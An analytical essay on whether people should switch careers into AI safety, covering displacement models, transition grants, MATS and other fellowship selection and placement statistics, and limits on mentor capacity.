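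Sorting could also get worse as the pool grows. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in his November 2025 essay *AI safety undervalues founders* that a field can attract many weak candidates without harm if later programmes and grantmakers keep their standards high. A commenter replied that the people a field tries to filter out learn to look like the people it wants, and some of them press it to lower its standards, so every signal of quality becomes less reliable. Kidd answered that he had felt little such pressure from people MATS turned down, but accepted that this might change. If the commenter is right, the best pool size could be much smaller than any of these formulas suggest, because adding applicants helps only if the field can pick out the good ones.

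### Would 178,000 people apply?

MacKinlay then asks how many people would apply if they understood displacement and cared about their real effect on the field. In his heavy-tailed illustration, the best pool is about 11,600 people, but about 178,000 enter. He attributes the gap to the difference between the $18,000 that a failed attempt costs the field and the hurdle for one more application, cd/r, which is only about $690 for Alice. She therefore has reason to keep applying long after her attempts have begun to do more harm than good. If this were right, calls to switch would be dangerous even if everyone who heard them was well informed and public-spirited.

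But people who understood their odds wouldn't behave like this. With 178,000 applicants for 24 posts, each has about a 1 in 7,400 chance of getting one. At MacKinlay's stopping point, one more applicant adds around $700 of impact a year, or $2,100 over three years, while six months of searching costs $25,000.

The error comes from treating a person's chance of getting a job as the chance that each application succeeds. If N people compete for K posts, each person's chance of getting a post is K/N. MacKinlay applies that chance to each of 24 applications a year, so his 24 posts can produce 576 offers. If every applicant seeks every post, the chance per application is only 1/N. Correcting this raises the $690 hurdle 24-fold, to about $16,700, which leaves little gap between it and the $18,000.

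Even these two figures aren't directly comparable, because MacKinlay multiplied Alice's cost by the discount rate but left the public cost as a full year's donations. A simpler comparison is one failed six-month search, which costs Alice $25,000 and charities $9,000. Spread over the three years for which a better hire would count, those losses come to about $8,300 and $3,000 a year. MacKinlay evidently used a public cost near $3,000 a year to get the best pool of 11,600, since with a tail parameter of 2 a cost of $18,000 would give only about 240.

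The table below gives the results for 24 posts and a mean impact of $100,000, ignoring any pay cut in the new job. The tail parameter of 2 roughly reproduces MacKinlay's illustration, though his settings were slightly different.

| | Exponential distribution | Heavy tail (parameter 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Best pool for the field | 800 | 8,500 |
| People who would apply, with a hurdle of $690 per application | 3,500 | 158,000 |
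| People who would apply, with a cost of $25,000 for the whole search | 290 | 1,100 |
| The same, if applicants take credit for everything the job achieves | 1,500 | 4,400 |

Once the error is corrected, the gap reverses and too few people apply. This is because any applicant who values impact as highly as the field does, and who bears personal losses on top of the public ones, will give up before the field would want them to. Pay cuts would discourage them further.

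Too many people may still apply if they misjudge their prospects. In the exponential case, nearly twice the ideal number of people enter if applicants ignore displacement. Advisers can encourage this mistake by describing how much good a job does without mentioning the odds of getting it or the person who would otherwise fill it. People can also overrate their chances, or want the work because it is interesting and prestigious. MacKinlay is right that badly informed enthusiasts can waste effort, but his model gives no reason to think that too many informed altruists will enter the field.

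His practical proposals still make sense after the correction, because Alice can't use her formula without knowing p. He wants employers to publish how many people apply, reach an interview and receive an offer, broken down by seniority. He also wants them to tell rejected candidates roughly where they ranked, and wants advisers to record and later check their predictions about the people they advise. He argues that the field would have no way of finding out if recruitment were doing net harm, but he doesn't claim that it currently is.

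### Grants and what a refusal means

Some funders will pay people to make the switch. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and periods of exploration, at any career stage. MacKinlay suggests using an application as a test. A grant lowers the cost of trying and is an encouraging sign, while someone who is refused should lower their estimate of their chances and keep their job.

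A funding refusal is an informative but noisy signal of a candidate's promise. Coefficient Giving may turn down promising people who have equivalent support from elsewhere, because it wants its money to make a difference. It judges candidates mainly on a CV, a budget and two statements of at most 250 words each, sometimes with a short interview. Refusals from Coefficient Giving and BlueDot, which runs its own transition grants, are not always independent, because the two began several weeks of evaluating applications jointly in May 2026.

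Suppose that one applicant in five would find a new job if they left their old one, and that the funder supports 60% of the applicants who would succeed and 20% of those who wouldn't. An applicant who gets a grant then has a 43% chance of success, and one who is refused has an 11% chance. Alice needs a 15% chance to break even, so she should try if she gets the grant and stay where she is if she doesn't. These percentages are invented, and a decision from a funder with worse judgement would change her chances less. But they show that applying can be worthwhile even if the funder makes mistakes, when the choice between switching and staying is close and an application takes only a few evenings.

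A grant also changes who bears the loss, which MacKinlay's advice doesn't account for. If a charity pays Alice's $25,000, a failure costs her almost nothing and costs the public $34,000, including the $9,000 she didn't donate. In the exponential example, the best number of searchers is about 210 if they are fully funded, compared with 800 if they pay their own way. A funder therefore needs to be choosier than Alice would be with her own money, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the switch is a bad bet if she pays for it herself.

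Coefficient Giving describes some past grant recipients who clearly succeeded. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in machine learning and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai planned to study technical safety, changed his plans when an internship came up, and now works on biological risks from AI at SecureBio. The funder chose these examples, so they don't show how often its grants work. Cai himself thinks the grant only sped up his move by several months.

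### Giving the money away

MacKinlay says that if Alice isn't sure about switching, she can donate what she was prepared to spend on trying, which is certain to do some good. He considers this the better choice for somebody in mid-career with a high salary, unless she has strong evidence both that a few people in the talent pool would contribute vastly more than the rest and that she is one of them.

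This sets a high bar, and it assumes that the $25,000 would otherwise go to charity. People who save enough to live for six months without work may not be willing to give that money away. If Alice would otherwise spend it on a kitchen, she would donate $9,000 less by stopping work. Anyone who gives generously from a large salary should still count those lost donations before resigning.

The donations lost in a career switch may also have gone to a different cause. One reader told MacKinlay that they were considering AI safety but currently gave only to animal welfare, which they thought was the most important issue. If that reader switched, animal welfare would lose money and AI safety would gain labour. MacKinlay agreed that expressing everything in dollars had let him avoid the question of how to compare the two. Two people with the same salary and chances of success could reasonably make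 opposite decisions because one cares more about the charities that would lose donations.

The dollar figures can also be made to support almost any conclusion. The student's calculation in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* values one more early-career safety researcher at about $5 million a year in donations to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. It assumes, among other things, a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 5% cut in that risk each time the field's cumulative research doubles, and a 30% discount factor for the possibility that someone equally good would have taken the job. The student says the 5% figure has no empirical basis. If D is $5 million, Alice should resign for a one in 600 chance of a job within six months.

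But if safety work is that valuable, donations that fund it are valuable too. If an organisation could employ a comparable researcher for $200,000 a year, each dollar given to it would do as much good as $25 given to GiveWell. If Alice would otherwise have donated her search money to that organisation, the cost of her search, measured in GiveWell donations, rises 25-fold, and she needs about a 4% chance of success to justify it. The student later accepted that one of the risk estimates was wrong, and a commenter calculated that correcting it made safety work look even more valuable. The correction would raise the value of safety donations by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect Alice's choice between searching and donating.

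It does help Alice to know whether organisations can turn money into good staff. In 2023 Karnofsky saw few obvious places to donate, and suggested on Cold Takes that people might set money aside and invest it in ways that would pay off if AI advanced quickly. The summary published with Todd's interview, *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), lists METR as a place that could use donations, with about 30 promising projects and enough staff to start one or two a quarter. That is at least as good a reason to apply to METR as to donate to it. Alice should donate if METR can find suitable people but can't afford them. If it has the money but can't find the people, and she is the sort of person it needs, working there would be much more useful than giving her $25,000.

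### Gambling less

The example so far has been Alice, who plans to give up a good salary to search. MacKinlay accepts that the gamble is better for people early in their careers. If recent graduates give up only $10,000 a year to search, and the other figures stay the same, the chance of success within six months that they need to break even falls from 15% to about 3%. Graduates also tend to donate less, so charities lose less when their searches fail. The model therefore supports appeals to students much more strongly than appeals to successful professionals, but it includes only the costs of the search, not whether the field can train the students who come.

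Experienced people can have more to lose by switching, but also a better chance of being hired. MacKinlay's applicants don't know where they rank in the pool, but a finance director usually knows that they aren't competing with 800 recent graduates. 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* reports that hiring managers still struggle to find experienced people who care about the subject and have run teams or built systems. One of the three people it profiles managed investment portfolios for five years before becoming head of finance at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. If someone like that has a 10% chance with each application, they have about a 70% chance of a job after 12 applications, and even a $50,000 search cost is worth risking. An equally successful person whose skills aren't in demand faces the same cost with little chance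 of a job.

People can often reduce the risk further by keeping their current job. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) describes volunteering for two organisations alongside other work, redesigning an events page for one and a website for the other. If a search takes only evenings and costs $2,000 a year in lost leisure, with 12 applications instead of 24, it breaks even when each application has about a 0.1% chance of success. At that level, a search is worth trying for almost anyone with a plausible case. Someone who works at a technology company can also try to get it to take AI safety more seriously. MacKinlay considers this option neglected, and it doesn't require competing for a post.

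Searching part-time is slower, and people with demanding jobs or small children may not have free evenings. It also rules out some support. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* require a full-time commitment and can't be combined with even a part-time job. BlueDot offers recipients introductions, regular advice and a review every three months, and expects them to spend their time talking to people and trying short projects, not studying alone. This arrangement could raise the chance of success enough to justify resigning. For anyone unsure of their chances, though, it makes sense to apply for jobs before resigning and to request such a grant only after a few encouraging interviews.

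Karnofsky's advice on Cold Takes to build the financial and psychological ability to change jobs later also fits the model well. Alice's savings remain useful if she stays in her current job. They let her leave quickly when a suitable post appears, and she can keep donating in the meantime. The main argument against waiting is that the period in which her work would matter may end before she switches.

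Founders are a different case because they add jobs instead of competing for them. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field had a lot of unused talent and that existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to absorb it. He had recently started an organisation and admitted the bias. Kidd, who has the same conflict of interest, makes a similar case in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He reports that MATS places 25% more people in research each year, while applications from would-be mentors are growing by 50% a year and applications from would-be fellows even faster. At those rates, the number of applicants for each place in research rises by at least a fifth every year.

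MacKinlay suggests founding an organisation instead of competing for existing posts, and his model shows how large the advantage could be. Under the exponential distribution, the top K of N applicants together do about Km × (1 + ln(N/K)) of good. Adding one post therefore adds m × ln(N/K), which is roughly what the best rejected applicant would have achieved. With 800 applicants for 24 posts, an extra post adds about $350,000 a year before subtracting the salary, while an extra applicant adds $3,000. By this estimate, creating one post does as much for the field as adding more than 100 applicants for existing ones.

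The comparison holds only if the new organisation's money wouldn't have paid for equally good posts elsewhere, and if the work is useful. The commenter who disagreed with Kidd about filtering doubted that it would be. The commenter expected that young people encouraged to start something in AI safety would, by default, end up selling training material to the big AI companies and probably make matters worse. Kidd replied that he knew of only two start-ups like that, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter was willing to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two.

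## What the fellowship figures show about selection and placement

Employers rarely publish the figures that Alice would need to estimate her chances, but several fellowships have reported how many people applied and how many got in. In May 2026, MATS also analysed its own selection process in unusual detail. Fellowships are the usual way into the field for would-be researchers, so a successful call to switch soon leads to more fellowship applications.

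### Twenty times as many applicants

The first full-scale MATS programme had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. It accepted a third of applicants, which implies about 94 applications. In late 2025 Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. That is about right, but most of the growth came early. The sixth cohort, in 2024, drew 1,184 completed applications, more than 12 times the 2022 estimate. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 applications for the next four cohorts. The pool hasn't quite doubled since 2024, so the twentyfold rise is weak evidence of the effect of recent appeals.

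The number of places grew too, but more slowly. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and in autumn 2026 MATS (2026) moved to three programmes a year. Other fellowships are about as selective. ERA, a summer programme for young researchers, took 31 of 631 applicants in an earlier year. Pivotal, a research fellowship, puts its own acceptance rate at around 3% and those of similar programmes at 1 to 5%.

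| Programme | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | about 94 | 31 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 | about 100 | 7% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| ERA, an earlier summer | 631 | 31 | 4.9% |

These rates depend on what counts as an application. The summer 2025 rate was 7% among people who completed every stage and 4.3% among everyone who started an application.

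A field-builder who tallied research fellowships in spring 2026 found that many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The same person expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such programmes during the year, about twice the whole field's 2025 headcount. At a 3% acceptance rate, filling that many places would take about 75,000 applications. So the bigger programmes must be easier to get into, or the same people must be applying repeatedly, and both are true to some extent. SPAR, Kairos's part-time remote programme, took about 300 people in one batch and paid them no stipend, and a quarter of the applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied there before.

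When a programme accepts 3% of applicants, some of the other 97% may therefore get into another programme. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. But the programmes look for similar things, so the results are not independent, and the true chance is lower for most people and much higher for a few.

Applying widely also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an application to the winter 2026 cohort of MATS alone: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The applicant received no offer but could reuse many of the answers elsewhere. MATS has since changed its process so that people apply to mentors only after the first cut, which should spare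 many unsuccessful applicants the longest part.

### How MATS sorted 2,203 people

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 round. A language model screened the initial applications, and 1,991 people passed. A language model then scored their materials, and 804 went on to apply to individual mentors. The other 1,399 applicants were out of the process before any mentor had reviewed them. Mentors invited 519 people to an interview or work test and ranked 189 whom they would like to take. MATS made 126 offers and put the remaining 63 on a waiting list.

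About three-quarters of applicants chose the Empirical track, where MATS based 50% of the score on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Mathematics was a fifth of the technical part, or 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the work they were applying for, which could lower the scores of people switching from other fields.

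Suppose each part is marked out of 100. A mathematician with full marks for research, mathematics and soft skills, but no programming or machine learning, would score 30 + 7 + 15, or 52. A machine learning researcher with directly relevant experience and 70 marks on every part would score 70. This weighting is reasonable for choosing people to run experiments, but the qualities that led Tsimerman and Gowers to appeal to mathematicians count for little in it. The Theory track should suit mathematicians better. About 5.2% of people who selected it got offers, compared with 6.4% for Empirical, though applicants could select both and some of the Theory group probably got offers for empirical work.

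People from outside the field have another disadvantage. MATS (2026) found that references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other kind of reference. They were also associated with slightly better performance later, but other parts of the application mostly accounted for that. A professor who answers a call in mid-career may have excellent references from people no MATS mentor has heard of.

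A first rejection is often not final. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers in summer 2026. Among Empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS plays down this second gap, but it is still large. The gap doesn't show that another year of preparation helps, because people who came close the first time may be the most likely to reapply.

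### A larger pool and an imperfect test

When MATS began advertising more widely a few years ago, it expected the average applicant to get somewhat worse. That need not lower the quality of the fellows, since the programme also has more good applicants to choose from, but the result depends on how well it can tell them from the weak ones. A falling acceptance rate doesn't show that quality has risen, because the rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply.

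MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave the participants. The applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS concludes that it can hope to spot people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking those in the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

These figures may understate how well applications predict ratings, because only people who got in have ratings, and they resemble one another more than the whole pool does. On the other hand, each analysis used several measures to explain the ratings of only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the apparent accuracy is luck. The ratings are also crude, since MATS found that mentors who liked a fellow tended to mark them highly on everything.

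In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected MATS applicant, the admitted one had the higher coding test score 70 to 78% of the time. Yet MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in three cohorts the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of fellows. MATS's overview recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. But weak coders get in only if they are strong in some other way, so coding can look useless among fellows even if it would help to separate good applicants from bad ones. The Winter 2027 round still includes a coding assessment of three to five hours.

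MATS also compared its overall score with results from a separate work test that 87 applicants took. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05, with an uncertainty range of about −0.17 to 0.26. These applicants, too, had already done well enough to reach that stage.

A simple model shows what this inaccuracy does. Suppose that applicants' true ability follows a normal distribution, and that their scores have a correlation r with it. If a programme picks the people with the best scores, their average ability is

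r × i

standard deviations above the average of the pool, where i is how far their average score is above the average. Taking the top 126 of 2,203 gives an i of about 2.0. If applications explain a quarter of the variation in performance, r is 0.5, so the fellows are on average one standard deviation better than the pool. Only about a quarter of the 126 best applicants would get offers. Even with an r of 0.7, which is very good for any selection test, fewer than half would.

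If the pool doubles and the newcomers are as good as the existing applicants, i rises to about 2.3. With r at 0.5, the fellows' average ability then rises by 0.14 standard deviations, half the gain from a perfect test. The gain disappears if reviewing the extra applications lowers r from 0.50 to 0.44. Reviewers at fellowships with thousands of applicants already have little time for each one. MATS has avoided some of this work by using language models, though many people who run such programmes distrust them for anything beyond removing obvious mismatches.

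The results so far are consistent with a small effect. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors rated 33% of fellows at eight out of ten or better in the cohort with 878 applicants, 25% in the one with 1,454 and 40% in the one with 1,296. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four cohorts that MATS compared. MATS reasonably considers keeping them there while taking more fellows an achievement, but mentors may also have changed their standard for an eight as the field became more competitive.

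This weakens the hope that a broad appeal will bring in somebody extraordinary. If the test can screen out the weakest applicants but can't rank the strongest, an exceptional newcomer will probably reach the mentors but then need luck to be chosen. Their chances are even lower if they have shown their talent in a distant field, because the formula scores such work lower.

### Places that stay empty

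The same tally that showed acceptance rates below 3% also showed that many fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, although people often say that AI safety has more good applicants than places. Some policy programmes left places empty despite plenty of applications. The tally didn't name the programmes or count the empty places, so it's unclear whether they amounted to a couple here and there or a third of the total.

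MacKinlay assumed a fixed number of posts, so the argument about displacement changes when a fellowship has empty places. If the fellowship accepts anyone above a certain standard until it is full, a good newcomer can take an empty place without displacing anyone. For example, if a programme has 40 places and only 2% of applicants meet its standard, 1,500 applicants would fill 30 places. Another 500, with the same share meeting the standard, would fill the remaining ten. Additional applicants below the standard would only add to the reviewers' work.

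The unfilled places therefore support calls aimed at people who would meet the programmes' standards, but not a general call for more applicants. If selection tests are as inaccurate as MATS's analysis indicates, some of the people those programmes turned away could have done the work. A programme could find them by giving borderline applicants a longer trial, which would probably cost less than another publicity campaign.

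But programmes may have reasons other than snobbery for setting the bar so high. A weak fellow takes up time that a mentor could give to someone else, so leaving a place empty may be less wasteful. The quality of applicants also seems to vary between programmes. ERA took more people than it had planned because the applications were so good. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026 whom at least one mentor had ranked, so it could probably have filled more places. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. The number of places therefore seems to limit how many fellows MATS takes, which gives donors a reason to fund more places there, though doing so would achieve nothing at a fellowship that already has empty ones.

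### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS has reported that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. It now reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". This figure may be lower because it includes people who finished in 2025 and had less time to find a job. Alongside the figure, MATS doesn't give a response rate or define what counts as work in these areas.

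The placement rate depends heavily on what counts as working in AI safety. MATS followed up 36 fellows from 2024 who had done well enough to receive an extension. Within five months, 61% were working on AI safety full-time and another 22% were doing some related work. The total, 83%, is close to the figure for alumni as a whole. But only 6%, or two people, were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a doctorate and 17% had found no employment. Independent research can be valuable, and some of these fellows surely found posts later, but readers who see "80% work in AI safety" will probably assume that those people have salaried jobs.

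Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest comparison. Clay looked up 647 people from nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job, and roughly estimated that 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When several readers were surprised that the figure was so high, Clay told them that he had no formal definition of AI safety work and had judged by eye, with help from AI tools.

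| Fellowship | People found | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

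The sample consists of people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, including 67 from Pivotal, which had 129 alumni by 2026. People who left AI safety have less reason to mention the fellowship, so those missing from the sample have probably left the field more often than those in it. The dataset also includes some current fellows, and counting them as working in the field would raise the figure further. Nor does it measure outcomes at a fixed time after completion, so someone who finished last month counts the same as someone who finished three years ago.

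More than a tenth of the people in the table did another fellowship afterwards, so 2,000 fellowships completed in a year don't yield 2,000 new workers. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026) lists "fellowship hopping" among the ways the field wastes talent. A commenter on Clay's post was less concerned, arguing that some people need three months of support to change career and others need six. Both could be right, since a second fellowship makes more sense for somebody who is learning quickly than for somebody who keeps applying because no employer has made an offer.

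Pivotal says its alumni have joined employers including the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and that a handful have founded organisations. These examples show that fellows can go on to such work, but not how often they do. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 voluntary responses. It warns that respondents were probably more successful than other alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound. The employment figures also look wrong, because they put 95% of respondents at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, and the two groups can't overlap that much unless the categories are very loose.

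### What they would have done anyway

Even a perfectly measured placement rate would be weak evidence about the effects of a general call to switch. If 75% of the 126 people with offers from MATS in summer 2026 end up in the field, they will be about 95 of 2,203 applicants, or 4%. Some applicants without offers will enter the field another way, but the placement rate excludes all of them, as well as everyone who heard the call and spent six months preparing but never applied.

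MATS also can't take credit for all 95. Fellowships look for people who already care about AI safety, and MATS has scored applicants on their motivation. Such people might well have entered the field without help. A programme that wants a high placement rate has good reason to choose them, but it might change more careers by taking equally able people who are undecided. According to the overview of talent pipelines, some fellows don't care much about catastrophic risk and so waste their mentors' time. These fellows are more likely to leave, but if they stay, the fellowship has probably made more difference to their careers than to those of fellows who were already committed.

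MATS has tried several times to find out what difference it makes, always by asking the fellows. In summer 2023 it asked what they might have done otherwise. MATS reported that half said independent research, 46% said studying on their own and 41% said working at a technology company, with more than one answer allowed. So a large share would have spent the summer on something similar, though probably with less supervision. In a 2024 survey of about 80 alumni, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 8% thought it had made their publication much better. These gains are useful, but people are bad at knowing what would have happened otherwise, and former fellows have some reason to be generous to the programme.

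When the 2025 survey asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill lets a fellow do better work, while a stronger CV may only help them beat another candidate to the same job. If the stronger CV helps employers choose more accurately, the field gains something, but less than the fellow does.

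Clay calls the counterfactual question the "golden egg" and says that several people who run fellowships want an answer. The best available method would be to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. Economists do this with university admissions. Students one mark above and one mark below the cutoff are nearly identical, so a large difference in their later lives is probably due to the university. MATS could compare the lowest-ranked people who got offers with those on its waiting list, and check two years later who was working in the field and what they had produced.

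*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reports that a few programmes already identify such near-misses. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter, and the Lateral Workshop tells its best unsuccessful applicants how close they came. Most programmes invite everyone to apply again. Following up near-misses would require little more than keeping their names and sending them a survey, though the survey would have to reach those who had lost interest.

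One cohort wouldn't be enough to compare fellows with near-misses. If 80% of fellows and 70% of near-misses ended up in the field, MATS would need about 290 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly five times the number on the summer 2026 waiting list, but with three cohorts a year, MATS could reach it in under two years. Many near-misses would also go to another fellowship or get into MATS the next time, so the comparison would measure MATS against the next-best option, and a small difference wouldn't prove that fellowships in general are useless.

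A large difference between fellows and near-misses could mislead too. Suppose ten jobs are open and employers like to see a fellowship on a CV. If ten fellows get the jobs and ten near-misses don't, the fellowship will appear to have produced ten careers, although the field employs the same number of people as it would have without it. To avoid this error, researchers would have to check whether the fellowship led employers to fill posts that would otherwise have stayed vacant, or to hire noticeably better people.

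Applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS are hardly typical of people who answer a general call. In summer 2026, everyone on the waiting list was in the top 9% of applicants. To learn how a call affects the person ranked 1,500th, somebody would have to survey a random sample of all 2,203 applicants two years later, asking what they were doing and what they had given up to try.

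## Whether there are enough people to supervise newcomers

Newcomers in a fellowship, or in a first research job after one, still need someone more experienced to tell them which questions are worth asking and when a result looks wrong. The field's mentor capacity is the number of newcomers that experienced people can supervise well at one time. Many critics of general calls think this capacity limits the pipeline more than anything else, and that more applicants do nothing to increase it.

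Fellows at MATS can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and many mentors give more. At the Alignment Research Center, a small group that tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, two or three hours a week is not uncommon, MATS tells applicants. Other mentors answer messages within a day or call extra meetings when a project gets stuck, and all of them have to think about the project between meetings. Most therefore take only a few fellows. In the winter 2024–25 programme, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, by MATS's count.

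Some managers supervise far more people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others each, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment team had 18. Giving 18 people three hours a week each would take 54 hours, so teams that large need people who can work with less supervision.

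### Why employers want people who need little supervision

The best evidence that supervision limits hiring comes from interviews with employers and funders that John Teichman conducted for MATS in late 2025. He spoke to people at nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so his conclusions about governance are weaker. He calls the results a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many people made each point. MATS runs a fellowship, so it also has an interest in his conclusion that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring.

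Teichman reports that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations without time to train anyone look for people who can set their own direction and contribute right away. Some find a three-month fellowship too short to show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

A capable recruit can therefore leave a team no better off. Suppose a junior researcher does work worth $2,000 a week but needs five hours a week of a senior colleague's time, which is worth $400 an hour. The team gains nothing, and if the junior needs six hours, it loses $400 a week. The k/N formula leaves out this harm. Kidd described the same calculation from the employer's side. He said that once an organisation has grown quickly to a certain size, the main question about a candidate is whether they are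 good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon manage others.

Supervision isn't always the obstacle. Teichman found that internal rules on headcount kept some large organisations from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

He also expects AI to make juniors harder to place. He reports that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI, while juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite the whole thing. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who can choose research directions and manage AI systems. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked the forecasts in its 2024 report on hiring, though he thought they had been roughly right. A year after the interviews, the forecast about juniors looks plausible, but the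 reason for it may be changing, because senior engineers will have less to correct as models write better code.

AI also makes a mentor's time more valuable, because a senior researcher who spends an afternoon with a newcomer could have spent it directing a team of AI agents. If AI doubles the value of the senior's time in the example above, and the junior's output stays the same, the team is worse off once supervision exceeds two and a half hours a week.

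### The mentors MATS turned away

Fellowships seem to have less trouble finding mentors than employers have finding supervisors. MATS has added mentors much faster than fellows since 2022. Its retrospective on winter 2023–24 covers a point midway through that trend, when MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors.

| MATS programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
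| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The last column understates how many fellows each mentor supervises, because several mentors may share one project. Even so, MATS doesn't seem to be running out of mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, about twice as many as MATS used, and it also had more offers than it needed the previous winter.

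Some of the applicants MATS turned down might have been poor mentors. For that winter programme, MATS asked 12 advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders to rate the applicants. It generally accepted those who averaged at least seven out of ten, and some who averaged between five and seven to keep the research varied. But it set these cut-offs partly to keep the total near 80 fellows, so it probably turned down some people who would have mentored well.

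This doesn't contradict what employers told Teichman. Helping somebody for a few hours a week over one summer is a much smaller commitment than employing them for years, and plenty of researchers can manage the first but not the second. Donors could pay for bigger fellowships now, but if employers still couldn't supervise the graduates, people would end up waiting for jobs instead of fellowships.

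### An illustrative example

As an illustration, suppose the field has 300 mentors who each take three people a year, and 9,000 people apply for those 900 places. One in ten gets in. If a successful appeal doubles the number of applicants to 18,000, the acceptance rate falls to 5%, the field still trains 900 people, and 9,000 more people are rejected. The programmes may choose slightly better people, if their tests can identify them. Adding 30 mentors, however, would create 90 more places.

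Critics infer from this that general calls only lengthen the queue. But defenders can use the same numbers to argue that calls also add mentors. If one in 300 of the extra applicants has enough experience to mentor, the appeal has brought in 30 mentors. The field can then train 990 people, a tenth more than before, although the acceptance rate still drops to 5.5% and most people who answered the appeal don't get a place.

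How these calls affect the supply of supervisors depends largely on who answers them. Kidd said that the median MATS fellow was 27 and that about 15% of fellows had doctorates, which suggests that the pipeline mostly attracts people who need mentors. But senior researchers may be applying to mentor or going straight into jobs, in which case the fellowship figures would not include them.

### When juniors become mentors

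The number of mentors can grow over a decade, because some of today's juniors will later supervise others. Suppose 5% of the people trained each year in the example start mentoring four years later, and no mentors leave. After ten years there are about 655 mentors and nearly 2,000 places a year. If 10% start mentoring, there are about 1,090 mentors. A field that turns away good juniors today will have fewer mentors later, which weakens the critics' case against recruiting them.

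Some juniors have already become mentors. MATS describes Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, as both an alumnus and a mentor. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Only three of them would need to become mentors to match the 5% in the example.

But the number of applicants is growing faster. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year. At that rate they double within about two years, while mentor capacity in the 5% example takes about nine years to double. Mentors who start in four years also won't help if human researchers have only three useful years left. And if employers stop hiring junior researchers because AI can do their work, they will also stop producing the senior researchers they say they need.

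### Taking more people per mentor

Mentors could take more people. If the 300 mentors took six each, they would train 1,800 a year. The field would end up with more independent researchers unless the crowding cut each newcomer's chance of becoming one by half or more.

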